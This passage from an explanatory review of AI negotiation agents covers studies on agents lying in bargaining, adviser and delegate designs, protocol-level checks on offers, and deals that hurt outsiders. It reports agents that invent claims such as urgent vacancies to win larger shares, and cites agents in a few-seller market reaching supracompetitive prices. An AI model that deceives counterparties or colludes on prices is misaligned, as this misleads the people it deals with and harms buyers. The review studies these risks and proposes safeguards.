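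The reputation effect looks far larger only because it is measured per whole unit, while the models' average reputation scores in these exercises ranged from 0.56 to 0.68. When the researchers scaled both effects by how much the differences typically varied, lying was associated with a share 1.9 points larger and a better reputation with a share 1.8 points smaller. Each effect is roughly the difference between splitting the surplus 50–50 and 52–48.

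The analysis adjusts for which two models were negotiating, so it concerns what happens when a model lies more than it usually does. It doesn't show that the most deceptive models win. Without a scaffold, Grok 4 had one of the lowest lie rates in these exercises and still took slightly more than half of the surplus on average.

It also doesn't prove that lying causes the larger share. Pushing hard might lead an agent to lie more, earn more and make a worse impression on the judges. The sample includes only deals that left both sides better off than walking away, so it excludes any negotiation in which a lie drove the partner away.

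These results concern how the sides divide the surplus, but lying could also reduce the joint value, because a trade depends on each side learning what the other cares about. If employers' agents often invent urgent vacancies, a candidate's agent has little reason to believe the next employer who really needs someone soon. The evidence for such a loss is weak so far, since in Li and colleagues' experiment permission to mislead made no clear difference to joint value. But those agents met as strangers. In a market where agents meet repeatedly, a record of which claims turned out to be true could give them a reason to be honest.

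### Advisers, coaches and delegates

Owners can also keep some control instead of handing the whole negotiation to an agent. Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Choose Your Agent*, tested three ways of doing so with 243 people in groups of three. The groups traded coloured chips with private values, as in Qian and colleagues' experiment. Each group played three games, one with each kind of help:

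- An *adviser* recommended a move, which the person could accept or change.
- A *coach* commented on the person's own planned move.
- A *delegate* moved on the person's behalf, with no chance of a veto.

The adviser, delegate and coach all used Gemini 2.5 Flash with the same scaffold, and people could ignore the help on any turn. Afterwards, 44% said they would choose the adviser for future games, 19% the delegate and 15% the coach, while 21% wanted no AI.

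The results were nearly the reverse. In an earlier experiment, groups without AI reached 53.7% of the maximum surplus. Groups with access to the delegate reached 8.4 percentage points more, compared with 2.6 for the coach and 0.6 for the adviser. Only the delegate's difference was statistically significant (*p* = 0.033), and it was not significant after correcting for testing three kinds of help (*p* = 0.10).

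Zhu, Thain and colleagues attribute the difference to a "human filter". People edited 29% of the proposals they requested from the adviser, and made the trades smaller more often than larger. Only 30.5% changed their offer after hearing from the coach. When deciding whether to accept someone else's offer, people stuck with their first decision 96% of the time, even if the coach recommended the opposite.

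The filter can't be the whole explanation, though. Trades that began with AI help were about as numerous and valuable in the adviser games (158 trades, averaging 3.20 in joint surplus) as in the delegate games (160 trades, averaging 3.29). Trades people proposed on their own differed more, averaging 2.68 in the adviser games and 3.11 in the delegate games. The researchers suggest that good proposals from delegates improved everyone's offers, but they warn that stronger bargainers may have chosen to bargain for themselves when the alternative was a delegate.

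The delegate's effect is also suspiciously large. In simulations where agents made every move, groups reached 59.5%, or 5.8 points more than people did. People with access to a delegate apparently gained 8.4 points, though they used it for only about half of their proposals. Chance is a simpler explanation for part of the gain, although a mixture of people and agents might do better than either alone. Time pressure may also have contributed, since the AI took about 10 seconds of each 60-second turn to answer, leaving people less time to consider its advice.

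The finding about preferences is more secure. People liked the adviser because it left them in control, and it would have come out ahead in satisfaction surveys even though it added little or nothing to the group's surplus. Zhu, Thain and colleagues therefore recommend measuring results for the whole group, and they suggest a delegate that acts unless its owner vetoes the move within a short period.

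### What a rule can guarantee

A marketplace can also set rules for how agents negotiate. Many agents already communicate through the Agent2Agent protocol, a standard from Google that lets agents from different companies find each other and exchange tasks. It specifies how messages travel but doesn't ensure that the resulting deals are good. Albayaydh and Zhao propose adding fixed formats for offers and a program that checks every message before the other side receives it. The program returns messages that break the rules, flags unusual ones and keeps a log.

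The test used a simple trade in which two agents divide 100 units of good A and 100 units of good B. One agent values a unit of A at 2 points and a unit of B at 1, while the other has the opposite values. The best deal gives each agent all of the good it values more, for a joint value of 400 points. Splitting both goods evenly yields 300 points, or 75% of the maximum. The table gives the average share of the maximum in completed deals, with 30 negotiations in each condition.

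| Model | Free conversation | Fixed format | Fixed format and checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.3% | 75.8% | 78.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 76.1% | 83.5% | 82.8% |

In free conversation, neither model did noticeably better than an even split. The fixed format helped Llama 4 Scout recover about a third of the missing value. The checks made the results less variable but did not clearly raise the average for either model.

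That isn't surprising, since the checks don't test for trades. A rule about valid messages can stop an agent from changing a deadline or offering more units than exist, but it allows an even split. One check flags any offer that is worse for its sender than the sender's previous offer, so it also flags every ordinary concession.

Other rules change which strategy is best for an agent. In a second test, Albayaydh and Zhao had three agents submit sealed bids for an item worth 90, 65 and 40 to them. The highest bidder won but paid only the second-highest bid. Under this rule, no agent can do better than to bid its true value. If everyone does so, the first agent pays 65 and gains 25. Bidding less wouldn't lower the price it pays and might lose it the item, while bidding more would change the result only by winning the item for more than it was worth to the agent.

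The auction rule protects honest bidders from exploitation without requiring them to understand their rivals. In ordinary haggling, an agent that honestly reveals its limit depends on the other side not to exploit it, however skilled the agent is.

The agents still have to act on the incentive. Llama 4 Scout bid exactly 90 in all 30 auctions, but Llama 3.1 8B did so only once, and its bids ranged from 75 to 100. The item went to the right agent every time, so an operator who logged only the outcomes would have seen no difference between the models.

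When both sides have private information, no bargaining rule is both Pareto-efficient and safe from strategic misreporting, as Qian and colleagues note. In a third test by Albayaydh and Zhao, three agents had to divide five tasks and succeeded in only one of 24 attempts. However, the test required unanimous agreement on an exact assignment within six rounds, which may have been too hard for a small model under any rule.

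A more modest rule could still prevent some of the losses from fixed-pie thinking. In the job offer, both sides could submit sealed start-date preferences before the talks, and a match would be binding. The candidate and the employer would then get the early start even if each was convinced that the other wanted a late one. With every other issue settled at the middle level, that raises the deal from 58–58 to 68–68. The rule doesn't guarantee honesty, because a candidate who hoped to trade the early start for a higher salary could submit a false date. But honest pairs would avoid the loss from the incompatibility error without either agent having to change its beliefs.

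### Good deals at other people's expense

Joint value measures what a deal is worth only to the parties who make it. *Thinking Beyond the Bargaining Table* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) opens with Volkswagen and BMW, which the European Union accused in 2021 of agreeing to delay technology that reduces diesel emissions. The agreement lowered both companies' costs, but the public faced higher healthcare costs and had less access to cleaner cars.

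The researchers ran four experiments with 458 people, and three of the experiments used face-to-face negotiations. The agreements also affected outsiders who had no say in them. Negotiators reached better joint outcomes for themselves than for the outsiders, although they could have helped the outsiders without giving up any joint gains.

This neglect disappeared when the outsiders benefited from the same things as the negotiators and persisted when their interests were opposed, although the negotiators could have helped without losing anything in either case. The pattern resembles fixed-pie thinking about outsiders, since negotiators who see opposed positions may stop looking for a way to help. In the last experiment, prompting people to think about how the parties depended on one another reduced the gap and improved outcomes for everyone, including the negotiators. A developer could put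 a similar prompt into an agent's instructions, though it may not affect a model the way it affects people.

Agents skilled at finding joint value could also collude. Suppose two shops each sell 100 units a week at $10, and their customers can't buy elsewhere. If both raise the price to $12, together they earn $400 more a week. A higher price is a compatible issue for the shops, so an agent that looks for interests it shares with the other side may well discover it. An agent that wrongly assumed the shops' interests were opposed could miss it, which would benefit the customers.

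There is some evidence that language models can reach such outcomes. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026), a review of how models and people differ in strategic games, cites a 2024 study in which agents in a market with few sellers reached "supracompetitive prices and profits", meaning above the competitive level. The finding doesn't show that models which are better at finding trades collude more, or that the agents intended to harm buyers.

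A concern for fairness may not protect buyers either. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) found that fairness was central to the reasoning of agents in a game where competing firms decide how much to produce. Buyers aren't players in such a game, so if the firms each cut production by the same amount to raise the price, they would be treating each other fairly while buyers paid more.

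Training agents to maximise joint value could make this worse if the training includes talks between competitors, because the reward would count the shops' extra $400 and ignore the customers' loss. A marketplace could forbid competitors' agents from discussing prices, but sellers can also raise prices together without exchanging messages, by watching each other. To detect that, an operator would have to log prices as well as conversations and include customers in its measure of joint value. With customers included, the total in the example wouldn't have risen, and it would fall if the higher price made some of them stop buying.
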